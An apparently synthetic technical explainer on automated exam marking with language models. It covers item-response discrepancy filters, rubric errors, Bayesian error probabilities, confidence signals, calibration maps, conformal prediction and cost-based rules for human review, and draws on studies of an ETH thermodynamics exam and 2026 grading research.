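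One reason is that all ten runs used the same transcript, so pages the transcription software couldn't read got consistently low marks. The group therefore recommended that a person check very low scores regardless of their spread.

The 2024 study also compared passes and fails, using a pass mark of 24 derived from the automated scores. The published rates imply that the software passed 94 students, 89 of whom had also passed under human marking. But it failed half of the 179 students who had passed under human marking. Its passes were therefore far more trustworthy than its fails, and rule P applies the same asymmetry to individual marks.

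Kortemeyer and Nöhl tested the 2PL filter on the same 252 scripts, which ran to 3,041 handwritten pages. Their study appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and in a journal in April 2025. Transcribing and marking each script cost about $7, roughly what a teaching assistant paid $20 an hour earns in 20 minutes. The table gives the straight-line fit of automated to human points. Perfect agreement would give a slope of 1, an offset of 0 and an R² of 1.

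| Settings | Coverage | Slope | Offset (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, final rubric | 100% | 0.48 | 1.4 | 0.43 |
| C = 0.1, U = 0.5, rule P off | 80% | 0.81 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| C = 0.1, U = 0.5, rule P on | 50% | 1.04 | 3.4 | 0.91 |
| C = 1.0, U = 0.9, rule P on | 21% | 1.06 | 0.4 | 0.96 |

Kortemeyer and Nöhl concluded that the three settings together let an examiner trade coverage for agreement. The table provides much less evidence about the effect of the discrepancy itself. R² rose from 0.72 to 0.91 when they turned on rule P without changing U. It reached 0.96 with a much looser U because they then accepted only full credit. For a mark of 1, the discrepancy is 1 − p, so a threshold of 0.9 refers only the full marks that the 2PL gave a probability of 10% or less. They also report that performance barely changed with U except at its extremes.

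The first jump in R², from 0.43 to 0.72, is hard to attribute to any one change because the study applied U, converted fractional marks to full or no credit, and left out the parts with only zeros, all at once. Filtering can also raise R² for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The study is therefore good evidence that awards of credit were more reliable than refusals, but weak evidence that the 2PL found the bad marks.

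Leaving out the all-zero parts also made the results look better. Kortemeyer (2026), in *What a difference two years make*, notes that human markers had given some credit in 43% of these parts. In real use, those candidates would lose points for work they had done unless someone checked every part that appeared to have been skipped.

### Rubric errors that the statistics missed

Human markers often revise a rubric when they find that a criterion is ambiguous or that many students have solved the problem in an unexpected way. At ETH, Kortemeyer and Nöhl also used the same statistics to try to do this from the automated marks alone. They looked for items with a large spread over the ten runs, an implausible difficulty or discrimination, or unusual correlations with other items. They rewrote the suspicious items, had the software mark those parts again, and repeated the process once.

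Agreement got slightly worse, with R² for the unfiltered totals falling from 0.48 to 0.43 after the first revision and staying there after the second. The warning signs also changed. After the first round, an item that nobody had rewritten acquired a negative discrimination. After the second, new outliers appeared in three parts that the researchers had left alone in that round. This can happen because new marks on some items change the estimated abilities, which in turn change the parameters of the other items.

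The statistics did not reveal some real mistakes in the rubric. Two items in part 1(b) contained copy-and-paste errors from the sample solution. Two others required a correct explanation without specifying what counted as correct. None of the four stood out on any of the three measures or had a clear effect on the discrepancies. This may be because few students attempted those parts. The language model also had the text of the problem, so it could probably work around a typo.

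Kortemeyer and Nöhl rejected their hypothesis that statistics could improve the rubric. They found no alternative to careful proofreading, and planned to replace the revision cycle with simple warnings for obviously broken items.

### What the discrepancy measures

The discrepancy is easiest to interpret when the automated mark is either 0 or 1. If the marker gives credit, u = 1 − p. If it refuses credit, u = p. In both cases,

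u = 1 − (the probability that the 2PL gave to the mark awarded)

The discrepancy therefore measures how surprising a mark is. With U = 0.2, the filter accepts credit only if p was already above 0.8, and a refusal only if p was already below 0.2. When p is between these values, the filter refers every mark to a human, however good the marker is.

That middle range can be wide. For p to reach 0.8, a(θ − b) has to reach ln 4, or 1.39. On the energy balance, with a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, the candidate's ability has to be at least 1.66. For p to be 0.2 or less, ability has to be −0.66 or lower. If abilities follow a normal distribution, about 5% of candidates are above the upper limit and 26% below the lower one. The other 69% would have this item marked by hand.

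Better marking wouldn't change this much. Suppose the marker never makes a mistake and the 2PL is exactly right. A candidate with probability p gets credit with a discrepancy of 1 − p, or no credit with a discrepancy of p. The average discrepancy is

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, this is 0.5, even though every mark is correct. Items provide the most information about a candidate's ability when their difficulty matches it, and the filter treats correct marks on these items as highly uncertain.

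Partial credit creates the reverse problem. If ten runs average 0.5 on an item where p is also 0.5, the discrepancy is zero. But a p of 0.5 favors neither success nor failure, and the marker may have given full credit in five runs and none in the other five. With rule P off, the filter still accepts the mark as if it were certain, and the credit threshold turns it into a full point or nothing.

### The probability that a mark is right

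An examiner would rather know how likely the mark is to be correct. Bayes' rule gives the answer if p is the probability that the candidate deserves credit and the marker's sensitivity and specificity are known. For a mark of "correct", it is

P(right) = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

For a refusal, it is

P(right) = (1 − p) × specificity / ((1 − p) × specificity + p × (1 − sensitivity))

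Both formulas follow from the joint model of Bengs and colleagues. The table applies the first formula to a stronger marker, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and a weaker one, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8.

| Expected mark p | Discrepancy of a "correct" mark | P(right), stronger marker | P(right), weaker marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
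| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At p = 0.5, the stronger marker's "correct" is 95% likely to be right, but its discrepancy is 0.5, so an acceptance threshold of 0.2 would send it to a human. This happens because the discrepancy doesn't include how much the mark changes the odds that the candidate deserves the point. A "correct" multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19 if it comes from the stronger marker and by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 if it comes from the weaker one. The Bayesian probability equals 1 − u only when this factor is 1, meaning the marker is as likely to credit a bad answer as a good one, so the filter in effect treats every mark as uninformative.

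For credit awarded on a single item, with constant error rates, the discrepancy and the Bayesian probability still put the candidates in the same order, because both depend only on p. An examiner could then make the filter work well by choosing the right U. To accept only credit that is at least 95% likely to be right, the examiner would set U to 0.5 for the stronger marker and about 0.19 for the weaker one. But an exam has many items, and the same U applies to all of them. If the software is as good as the stronger marker on derivations but only as good as the weaker one on diagrams, a credited derivation with p = 0.6 is 97% likely to be right, while a credited diagram with p = 0.8 is only 95% likely to be right, even though its discrepancy is half as large.

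Such differences do occur on the PISA reading questions that Bengs and colleagues studied, where false-positive rates ranged from 1.7% to 49%, depending on the question and the program. On one question, the transformer gave credit to 1.7% of wrong answers but refused it to about 42% of right ones. If a test-taker had an even chance of deserving the point, a credit from this program would be 97% likely to be right and a refusal only 70%, yet the discrepancy would be 0.5 for both. This difference in reliability is also the best argument for rule P, which treats the two kinds of mark differently without needing the error rates.

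A human should still check extremely surprising marks. At p = 0.05, even the stronger marker's "correct" is no more likely to be right than wrong. The Bayesian calculation also has a drawback, because it needs human marks to estimate p and the marker's error rates, and Kortemeyer and Nöhl aimed to do without human marks.

Discrepancies are largest when a weak candidate is given credit or a strong one is refused it. Suppose a weak candidate has a 10% chance of deserving credit on each of 1,000 items, and the stronger marker marks them all. It gives 140 credits, of which 45 are undeserved. All 140 have a discrepancy of 0.9, so a typical U refers them. This catches 45 of the marker's 50 errors, but two-thirds of the referred marks are correct. The other five errors are refusals of deserved credit, which stand when rule P is off. For a strong candidate, the errors the filter misses are undeserved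 credits. The uncorrected errors therefore tend to favor candidates who are already doing well.

A referral doesn't take points away from a candidate, but it means some students get much more human attention than others. Kortemeyer and Nöhl found that consistently large discrepancies were associated more with particular students than with particular items, and suggested unclear handwriting as a cause. Uneven preparation could have the same effect. Students at ETH know they can pass without attempting every problem, and many choose which ones to work on. A student who has mastered engines but not freeze-drying doesn't fit a model that gives each student a single ability, and neither does one who finds an unusual but valid solution.

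### Fitting the model to the marks it checks

So far, p has been the probability that the candidate deserves credit, but it means something else in the ETH filter because Kortemeyer and Nöhl estimate it from the automated marks. They compare their method to posterior predictive checking, in which statisticians look for data that a model can't reproduce and conclude that something is wrong with the model. Kortemeyer and Nöhl suspect the marks instead. That only works if the model is more trustworthy than the marks, and here the model is estimated from those same marks.

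Imagine an item on which 60% of candidates deserve the point, but a mistake in the rubric makes the software refuse half of them. It never gives undeserved credit. The success rate in the automated marks is now 30%, so the 2PL concludes that the item is hard. For a typical candidate, p drops from 0.6 to 0.3, with these results:

| Automated mark | Chance that it is right | Discrepancy with p = 0.6 | Discrepancy with p = 0.3 |
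|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 100% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| No credit | 57% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With U = 0.5 and rule P off, a filter based on the human marks would accept the credits and refer the refusals. The filter based on the automated marks instead accepts refusals, which are wrong 43% of the time, and refers correct credits to a teaching assistant.

Something similar happened on the real exam. In part 4(b), the software rejected every answer to an item about the pressure inside the freeze-dryer. When every mark for an item is zero, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite, so p and the discrepancy are both close to 0 for everyone. The item's marks also varied less between runs than those of almost any other item. Kortemeyer and Nöhl noticed the item because it stood out in a graph of correlations between items, and they merged it with a neighboring one.

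The same thing can happen to a candidate. If the transcription fails on most of a script, the marks are low throughout, the estimated ability falls, and each further refusal looks normal. The repeated error makes the marks on different items agree, just as a repeated error undermined the 2024 filter by making its ten runs agree.

Software that judges a solution as a whole would make this worse. In the 2024 study, Kortemeyer and colleagues found that the automated marks on different rubric items correlated much more strongly with each other than the teaching assistants' marks did. They suggested that the software had trouble recognizing that one step was right and the next one wrong. Marks based on a general impression of the script fit a single-ability model very well. They would raise the estimated discriminations, push p towards 0 or 1 and shrink the discrepancies without being any more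 accurate.

The clearest warning comes from part 2(a), where students had to draw the process in an aircraft engine as a diagram. The discrepancies there indicated what Kortemeyer and Nöhl called "surprisingly high certainty", and the filter rated the automated marks among the safest on the exam. But when Kortemeyer later compared those marks with human ones, the two were almost unrelated (R² = 0.08). The older measure, the spread over the ten runs, had been large on most of those items, so it would have given a better warning.

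An examiner could refit the 2PL without the mark being checked, so that the mark doesn't affect its own expected value. This would matter most for candidates who attempted few items. It wouldn't help with a faulty rubric or a bad transcript, because the other marks share the error. To keep shared errors out of the model, the examiner would have to estimate the difficulties and discriminations from outside evidence, such as human marks on a sample of scripts.

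### Marking the same exam again in 2026

In November 2026, Kortemeyer published results for the same 252 scripts with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The model received each student's entire exam as a PDF, along with the problems, worked solutions and rubric. It marked the handwriting and diagrams without a transcript. It marked each script once instead of ten times, and gave each of 95 criteria full credit or none. The prompt allowed follow-through credit, which rewards later steps that are correct given an earlier error.

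Kortemeyer chose three parts of the exam to compare the systems from all three studies. The table shows R² between automated and human marks, with no filter applied.

| Part | Type of work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1(b) | Derivation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 2(a) | Diagram | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 3(a) | Calculation | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

For the whole exam, R² was 0.94 before any filtering, higher than the 2025 system achieved on the half of the marks it kept at its middle setting. The slope was 0.997 and the offset +1.85 points, so GPT-6 Astra was more lenient than the teaching assistants by nearly the same amount across the whole range of scores. A student who got exactly the pass mark of 26 points from the teaching assistants would get about 27.8 on the fitted line.

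The leniency varied within each part. For the calculation in part 3(a), which was worth 5.5 points, the fitted line predicts 1.1 points for solutions that the teaching assistants gave zero and 5.4 for those they gave full marks, so the leniency helped only the weaker solutions.

The new system used a different filter, in which GPT-6 Astra flagged parts for human review when, for example, the writing was illegible, a student had given two conflicting final answers, or the rubric was ambiguous in a way that affected the mark. A flag on any criterion removed the whole part from the comparison. This left 62.8% of the marking decisions (13,453 of 21,420, counted with the 85 items of the older rubric). For these, R² was 0.98, with a slope of 1.01 and an offset of 1.2 points. Coverage was only 45.7% on the aircraft-engine problem, which includes the diagram, and between 63.7% and 71.7% on the other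 three.

The model raised flags by criteria that nobody can inspect. Unlike the 2PL filter, it also has no threshold that an examiner could adjust to get 80% coverage or fewer errors among the accepted marks. And 62.8% of the decisions isn't 62.8% of the work, since some marks take a person much longer to check than others.

Kortemeyer argues that none of the three filters tried on this exam gives a calibrated probability that a mark is correct. Agreement between runs shows that the software marks consistently, and a small discrepancy shows that a mark fits the pattern of the class. A review flag points to a specific difficulty in reading or interpreting the work. Any of these may help an examiner decide which marks to check first. But an examiner can't convert a spread of two points, a discrepancy of 0.3 or the absence of a flag into a statement such as "95% of these marks are right" without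 checking a sample against human marks.

The improvement since 2024 is too large to dismiss, and it was present before any filtering. We don't know how much of it comes from the model, because nearly everything else changed too. The 2026 system had no transcription step, processed the whole exam at once, and used a new rubric with different rules for partial credit. Its prompt explicitly addressed inconsistencies in the reference solution, while the 2025 rubric still contained the errors in part 1(b). GPT-6 Astra's training data may also have included the exam and its solutions, although these wouldn't have shown what a particular student wrote.

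Nobody re-marked the disputed answers, so some of the remaining differences from the human marks may be mistakes by the teaching assistants or reasonable disagreements about partial credit. The three filters were also never tested on the same set of marks. Kortemeyer did not fit a 2PL to the 2026 marks, so it is unknown whether the discrepancy would reveal errors that the model's own flags miss.

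## Measuring and correcting the marker's own confidence

GPT-6 Astra's review flags were binary, but an examiner can also get a graded measure of confidence from a language model. The three usual sources are the probabilities the model computes for its verdict, the agreement between repeated runs, and a confidence rating requested in the prompt. Unlike the item-response discrepancy, none of them depends on how the rest of the class did. With enough reference marks, an examiner can turn any of them into an estimate of how likely a mark is to be right.

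### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues had models answer "yes" or "no" to whether a response met a rubric item. They measured confidence as the total probability of all variants of the chosen answer, such as "yes" and "Yes", among the 20 most probable tokens. This takes only one run, but the examiner needs access to the probabilities. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, notes that Anthropic doesn't provide them and that OpenAI disables them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4.

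A token probability depends on everything the model has already written. If the model has just written that the energy balance has the wrong sign, it will give "no" a probability close to 1, even if the mistake is in the transcript rather than the student's work.

To measure agreement, or self-consistency, the examiner runs the same prompt several times, takes the most common mark and uses its share of the runs as the confidence. If four runs out of five agree, the confidence is 0.8. This works with any model, but it takes more computation and gives only a coarse estimate. Five independent runs all give "yes" 59% of the time if each has a 90% chance of doing so, and 95% of the time if each has a 99% chance. A unanimous vote therefore can't separate these cases well, while a token probability might. In tests on mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026)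 found that answer probabilities varied between runs even when the answer stayed the same, and that this variation captured uncertainty that the answers didn't show.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes alongside the mark, so it needs no extra run or special access. Burleigh's prompt asked for a short justification, then the verdict, then the probability from 0 to 100 that the verdict was correct. However, the number is generated text, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its calibration changes with the wording of the prompt. The same paper notes that training models to follow instructions can worsen the calibration of their token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on either stated confidence or token probabilities and badly calibrated on the other.

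All three signals can miss a mistake made before marking began, such as a minus sign lost in transcription. Using several different models can expose one model's misreading of the rubric, but it exposes a transcription error only if each model reads the original page.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The examiner sorts the marks into bands by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The ECE is the average gap, with each band weighted by its number of marks. In this invented example, 200 marks fall into four bands:

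| Average confidence | Marks | Agree with reference mark | Accuracy | Gap | Marks × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 6 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 8 |

The last column adds up to 21, so the ECE is 21 / 200 = 0.105. This marker is overconfident in every band.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. The marks in the table are 73.5% accurate overall. If the software had given every mark a confidence of 73.5%, the ECE would be zero, but the examiner couldn't use the scores to choose which marks to check. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a band, for example if the software is overconfident about diagrams and underconfident about calculations.

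Confidence helps find wrong marks if it tends to rank them below correct ones. The usual measure of this ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct mark has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking scores 1. The bands in the table score 0.67, and the constant confidence of 73.5% scores 0.5.

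### Comparisons of the signals in 2026

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared the three signals on seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters and measured agreement using five runs. The models marked long chemistry answers (RiceChem), short science answers (SciEntsBank) and short answers about electrical circuits (Beetle). The table shows averages for the four larger models.

| Dataset | Measure | Stated confidence | Agreement | Token probability |
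|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | ECE | 0.150 | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| RiceChem | AUROC | 0.612 | 0.563 | 0.644 |
| SciEntsBank | ECE | 0.121 | 0.198 | 0.215 |
| SciEntsBank | AUROC | 0.639 | 0.550 | 0.657 |
| Beetle | ECE | 0.156 | 0.249 | 0.262 |
| Beetle | AUROC | 0.635 | 0.539 | 0.618 |

Stated confidence was best calibrated on all three datasets, but token probability ranked errors slightly better on two of them. Agreement did badly because all five runs matched on 89.5% of the marks. The average confidence from agreement was therefore about 97%, while the models were right only about three-quarters of the time.

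None of the signals ranked errors well. Even in the best run, only 19.5% of marks could be accepted if 95% of the accepted ones had to be right. The other two signals also clustered near the top of the scale, with 86% of values above 0.8, so an examiner who chose the natural-looking threshold of 0.5 would have accepted nearly every mark.

There is more than one way to measure agreement. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, tested 14 measures on 14 models and 14 questions, mostly from science, with five runs per answer. Four of the measures use only the marks, and the other ten compare the explanations that the models wrote. On average, the best at ranking errors was entropy, which depends on how the runs spread over all the possible marks:

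entropy = −Σ (share of runs giving the mark) × ln(share)

Suppose three runs out of five give 2 points. The majority share is 0.6 whatever the other two runs give, but the entropy is 0.67 if both give 1 point and 0.95 if one gives 1 point and the other gives 3. Entropy has no advantage on a right-or-wrong rubric item, where it and majority share always rank the marks in the same order.

All four mark-based measures had better average ranks than any of the ten that used explanations. But when Li and colleagues looked more closely at two public datasets, the order reversed for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of their models. They suggest comparing explanations once a marker is accurate enough to write informative ones. Which measure worked best also depended more on the question than on the model or prompt. Because the benchmark tested ranking and stability, it gives no evidence about calibration.

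Burleigh tested stated confidence in a cascade, where a small model marks everything and passes its least confident decisions to a larger one. Three experts had judged each of the 2,100 decisions, which came from conversations between high-school students and a mathematics chatbot. For each pair of models, Burleigh looked for the cheapest confidence threshold that kept kappa (agreement beyond chance) within 0.02 of the large model's.

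| Small model → large model | AUROC | ECE | Passed on | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model alone | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 0.042 | 7% | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano → GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 0.073 | 47% | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 0.097 | 13% | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

No threshold met the target for the Gemini pair, because the small model gave only three different confidence values, all close to 100%. The small GPT model passed cases on to the larger one at a high rate, which Burleigh attributes to underconfidence. But if its confidence had been uniformly too low, the search would simply have selected a lower threshold. The more likely reasons are that its confidence ranked cases less well than Claude Haiku's did, and that the gap in accuracy between the two GPT models was larger.

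A larger model isn't a substitute for a human reviewer. On the 139 decisions that Claude Haiku passed on, kappa was 0.21 for the small model and only 0.47 for the large one. Confidence was also much less informative on the 213 decisions where the experts had split two to one, with AUROC falling to between 0.51 and 0.62, depending on the model. Some of that fall may come from the reference marks, since a two-to-one majority can easily be wrong.

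Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, measured agreement over 20 runs and sent marks with low agreement to a person. Three small OpenAI models marked 46 students' answers to 130 programming questions. Four of the researchers had also marked the answers, and their most common mark was the reference. The researchers tuned the agreement threshold on the first assignment and fixed it at 0.7 for the other four. The February 2026 preprint and the March journal version report the same experiment.

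The abstract reports a 40–90% reduction in manual marking time, but the reduction depended on the assignment and the models. It reached 90% on the first assignment. On the other four, single models often cut manual marking time by more than 80% because each model's runs agreed, or nearly agreed, on many wrong marks, and nobody checked them. Pooling the runs of all three models separated right from wrong marks much better. With pooling, 84–91% of students' assignment grades fell within the range of the human markers' grades, but manual marking time fell by only 26–58%.

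A follow-up with larger models had a similar result. GPT-5 alone saved about 93% of marking time and put 87% of course grades in the human range. Pooling it with two weaker models raised the share of grades in that range to 96% but saved only about 40% of marking time. Disagreement between the models exposed some of GPT-5's consistent mistakes but led to many more referrals. The design also favors human review, because the replacement marks came from the same four people who had set the reference marks.

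Neither agreement between runs nor stated confidence ranks errors reliably enough for an examiner to use it without first testing it on the exam in question. Agreement is least useful when all the runs come from one consistent model, and stated confidence ranged from excellent to nearly useless among models of the same generation. None of these studies tested a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

### Calibration maps

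An examiner with reference marks can correct poor calibration, but poor ranking is much harder to fix. The correction is a calibration map, a function that turns a raw signal into a probability that the mark is right. Fitting one takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of responses and have people mark them. A sample of referred marks alone won't do, because it contains little evidence about marks with high confidence.
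2. For each mark, record the raw signal and whether the mark agreed with the reference.
3. Fit a function from the signal to the rate of agreement.
4. Check the function on human-marked responses that played no part in fitting it, and then apply it to the rest of the exam.

Logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. A common version works with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

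log-odds(right) = A + B × log-odds(raw confidence)

For the 200 marks in the ECE table, the best fit is A = −0.182 and B = 0.664. Because B is below 1, the map pulls high confidence down. Isotonic calibration assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Where accuracy does fall from one group to the next, the procedure merges the two groups, and the result is a step function instead of a smooth curve.

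| Raw confidence | After logistic map | After isotonic map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The isotonic map reproduces the accuracy in each band here because accuracy rises from band to band. If only 33 of the 60 marks in the third band had been right, its accuracy of 0.55 would have been lower than the second band's 0.60. The procedure would have merged the two bands and given all 100 marks a probability of 0.57. Isotonic maps can follow any rising pattern, but with few reference marks they also follow chance variation. Even the top band's accuracy of 85%, based on 80 marks, has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

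Temperature scaling is a simpler form of the logistic map. On a right-or-wrong item, it sets A to zero and divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, found that the best temperature ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, depending on the model. A raw confidence of 99% becomes 85% at a temperature of 2.7 and 62% at 9.0. The correction cut the ECE of token probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it left the items in the same order, so an examiner would find the same errors. For all six models, token probability ranked errors better than stated confidence or agreement did.

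Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found a calibration advantage for stated confidence when they compared raw signals, without any map. If a correction this simple removes most of the ECE, that advantage matters mainly to an examiner who has no reference marks. But a map can't add detail to a signal that has too few values. It would give every unanimous vote the same probability, perhaps 0.8, and the examiner still couldn't tell which fifth of those marks was wrong.

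Separate maps for different rubric items, or for credit and refusals, can improve the ranking across a whole exam when the marker is more reliable on some than on others. Each map needs its own reference marks, and a small course may not have enough.

In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) built temperature scaling into a complete marking system for short answers. After training on marked answers, their model had a confidence near 0.99 even when it was wrong. They computed the model's probability for every possible mark, chose the temperature that minimized the ECE on a separate human-marked set, and sent any mark with confidence below a threshold to a person. On three datasets, the system marked 35–65% of responses automatically with a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80.

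The system learns from the human corrections after each exam, so its calibration may change. Raikote and colleagues therefore refit the temperature on the marks the system accepted. They could do this because their test data included a human mark for every response. In real use, nobody would have checked the accepted marks, so an examiner would first have to get people to mark a sample of the responses behind them.

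### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible marks instead of a probability for one mark. The examiner chooses how often the set should contain the reference mark, say 90% of the time. With 99 human-marked responses, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each response, take the probability that the software gave to the reference mark and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the software found the reference mark unlikely.
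2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. In general, for n responses and a failure rate α, it is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new response, keep every possible mark whose probability, subtracted from 1, doesn't exceed the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set keeps every mark with a probability of at least 0.15. For example, if the software gives a probability of 0.04 to 0 points, 0.22 to 1 point, 0.66 to 2 points and 0.08 to 3 points, the set is {1, 2}.

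The method requires exchangeability, which means that the new response could have swapped places with any of the 99 without changing the statistics. Its result in step 1 is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This guarantee holds even if the software's probabilities are not calibrated, though poor probabilities make the sets larger.

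Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *Beyond the Score*, applied the method to essays with a 90% target. On an 11-point scale, the best-known of their models, Llama-3 8B, gave the exact human score for 54% of essays. Its sets averaged 2.8 scores and contained the human score 91% of the time. Karim and colleagues call this rate coverage, which differs from the share of marks that an examiner accepts without review. On Cambridge English essays, coverage was 88% for one model and 95% for another, although they write that it stayed within one percentage point of the target on every dataset. The sets from the model with 95% coverage averaged 2.3 of the three possible bands, so they ruled out very little.

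For mathematics, prediction intervals can be too wide to be useful. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used several conformal methods to build intervals around language models' ratings of written reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5. They tested the methods on about 200 solutions to school mathematics problems, using half for calibration. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, only two of the seven continuous-interval methods produced intervals that contained the human rating at least 90% of the time. Those intervals averaged 3.5 and 3.9 points wide, on a scale that spans 4 points.

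The guarantee is also an average over all responses. If one solution in ten is unusual, the sets could contain the reference mark for 94% of conventional solutions and only 54% of unusual ones, and the overall rate would still be 90%. On a right-or-wrong item, an examiner would refer a response when the set contains both marks. If this happens for 40% of responses, those sets always contain the reference mark, so the 10% of sets that miss it all fall among the other 60% of responses, where one accepted mark in six is wrong.

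Exchangeability is hard to defend when the calibration responses come from last year's exam, because a new question, rubric, model version or group of students can break it. The safest source of calibration responses is a random sample of scripts from the same exam. Even then, the guarantee concerns the reference mark, so the sets will include any mistake the human markers share.

### Adding an item response prediction

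A marker's confidence is based on the response being marked, while the expected mark under the 2PL, p, is based on the candidate's work on the rest of the exam. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) trains a classifier on human-marked answers, using stated confidence, token-based confidence, agreement between runs and a measure of how ambiguous the answer is, and then calibrates the result. Adding p as another input could combine the two sources of evidence.

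Bayes' rule shows roughly what the classifier should learn. Suppose 40% of candidates deserve the point for the energy balance, or odds of 0.67, and the marker's calibrated probability that a particular response deserves it is 0.80, or odds of 4. The calibrated figure already reflects the 40%, so the response multiplied the odds by 4 / 0.67 = 6. For the fictional student with p = 0.28, the odds before anyone reads the response are 0.39. Multiplying by 6 gives 2.33, or a probability of 0.70. For the stronger candidate with p = 0.77, the same calculation gives 0.95. An acceptance threshold of 10% uncertainty would send the first mark to a human and accept the second.

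This calculation assumes that ability affects the marker's confidence only through whether the response deserves credit. That may not hold, but a classifier can estimate how much weight to give p instead of using the weight from the formula. To avoid the ETH filter's circularity, p should come from item parameters fitted to human marks and exclude the mark under review. Because identical answers from two candidates can get different probabilities, the result should only be used to choose which marks a person checks, not to set scores.

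None of the four 2026 comparisons included an item response prediction, so nobody knows how many extra errors adding one would reveal. An examiner could test this on a human-marked sample by fitting the classifier with and without p and comparing how well the two versions rank errors on responses not used in the fitting.

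## Choosing how much uncertainty to accept

Whether an examiner should accept a mark depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how much work it would take to prevent one.

### The cost rule

Suppose a mark has a probability q of being wrong, an undetected error costs L and a human review costs c. Accepting the mark has an expected cost of q × L. Sending it to a teaching assistant who always marks correctly costs c. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

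q < c / L

If it is worth doing 20 reviews to prevent one undetected error, the examiner should accept marks that have less than a 5% chance of being wrong. This limit depends only on that ratio, so nobody has to put a price on an error. Reviewers make mistakes too, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the loss that remains after review to the cost of reviewing. If reviewers would get 2% of these marks wrong, the limit rises from 5% to 7%.

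The rule requires a real probability of error, so a calibration map must first convert the raw confidence score into one. The rule also treats all errors as equally serious, although a lost point matters most to a candidate near a pass mark.

Wrongly denying credit and wrongly giving it may not be equally harmful. Suppose a review still counts as a loss of 1, an undeserved point as a loss of 10 and a wrongly denied point as a loss of 40. The examiner should then accept an award of credit if its chance of being wrong is at most 10%, but accept a refusal only if that chance is below 2.5%. A human marks the responses in between, which are at least 2.5% but less than 90% likely to deserve the point. The fictional student's energy balance, with a combined probability of 0.70, goes to a teaching assistant, while the stronger candidate's, at 0.95, gets the point without review. If a review counted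 as a loss of more than 8, no mark would be worth reviewing, and the policy with the lowest expected loss would be to give credit whenever the probability was above 20%.

Rule P in the ETH filter is an extreme case, in which wrongly denying credit is so harmful that no denial is safe to accept. Kortemeyer and colleagues justify the rule by error frequency, because earlier AI markers wrongly denied credit more often than they wrongly gave it. But how often an error happens is separate from how much harm it does, and the frequency can change with the model, as GPT-6 Astra's leniency shows.

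*Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026), a study of software that reads handwritten answers, instead bases its choice on the harm errors cause, and treats wrongly denying credit as the harmful error. The setting it chose for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly denied credit 14 times across 3,141 answer positions. On an example grading scale, fully automated marking with this setting lowered the grades of three of the 61 exams and raised four, while a simpler setting lowered twelve and raised none. That ranking of harms suits an ordinary course exam, but on an exam that licenses doctors, an undeserved pass could do more damage than an undeserved fail.

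When the number of reviewers is fixed and they can check only 3,000 of 15,000 marks, they should review the marks with the highest expected harm from error. If all errors are equally harmful and the reviewed mark least likely to be wrong has an 8% chance of error, the staffing level implies that preventing one error is worth 12.5 reviews. An examiner who thinks it is worth more than that has an argument for more staff.

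### The curve of error against coverage

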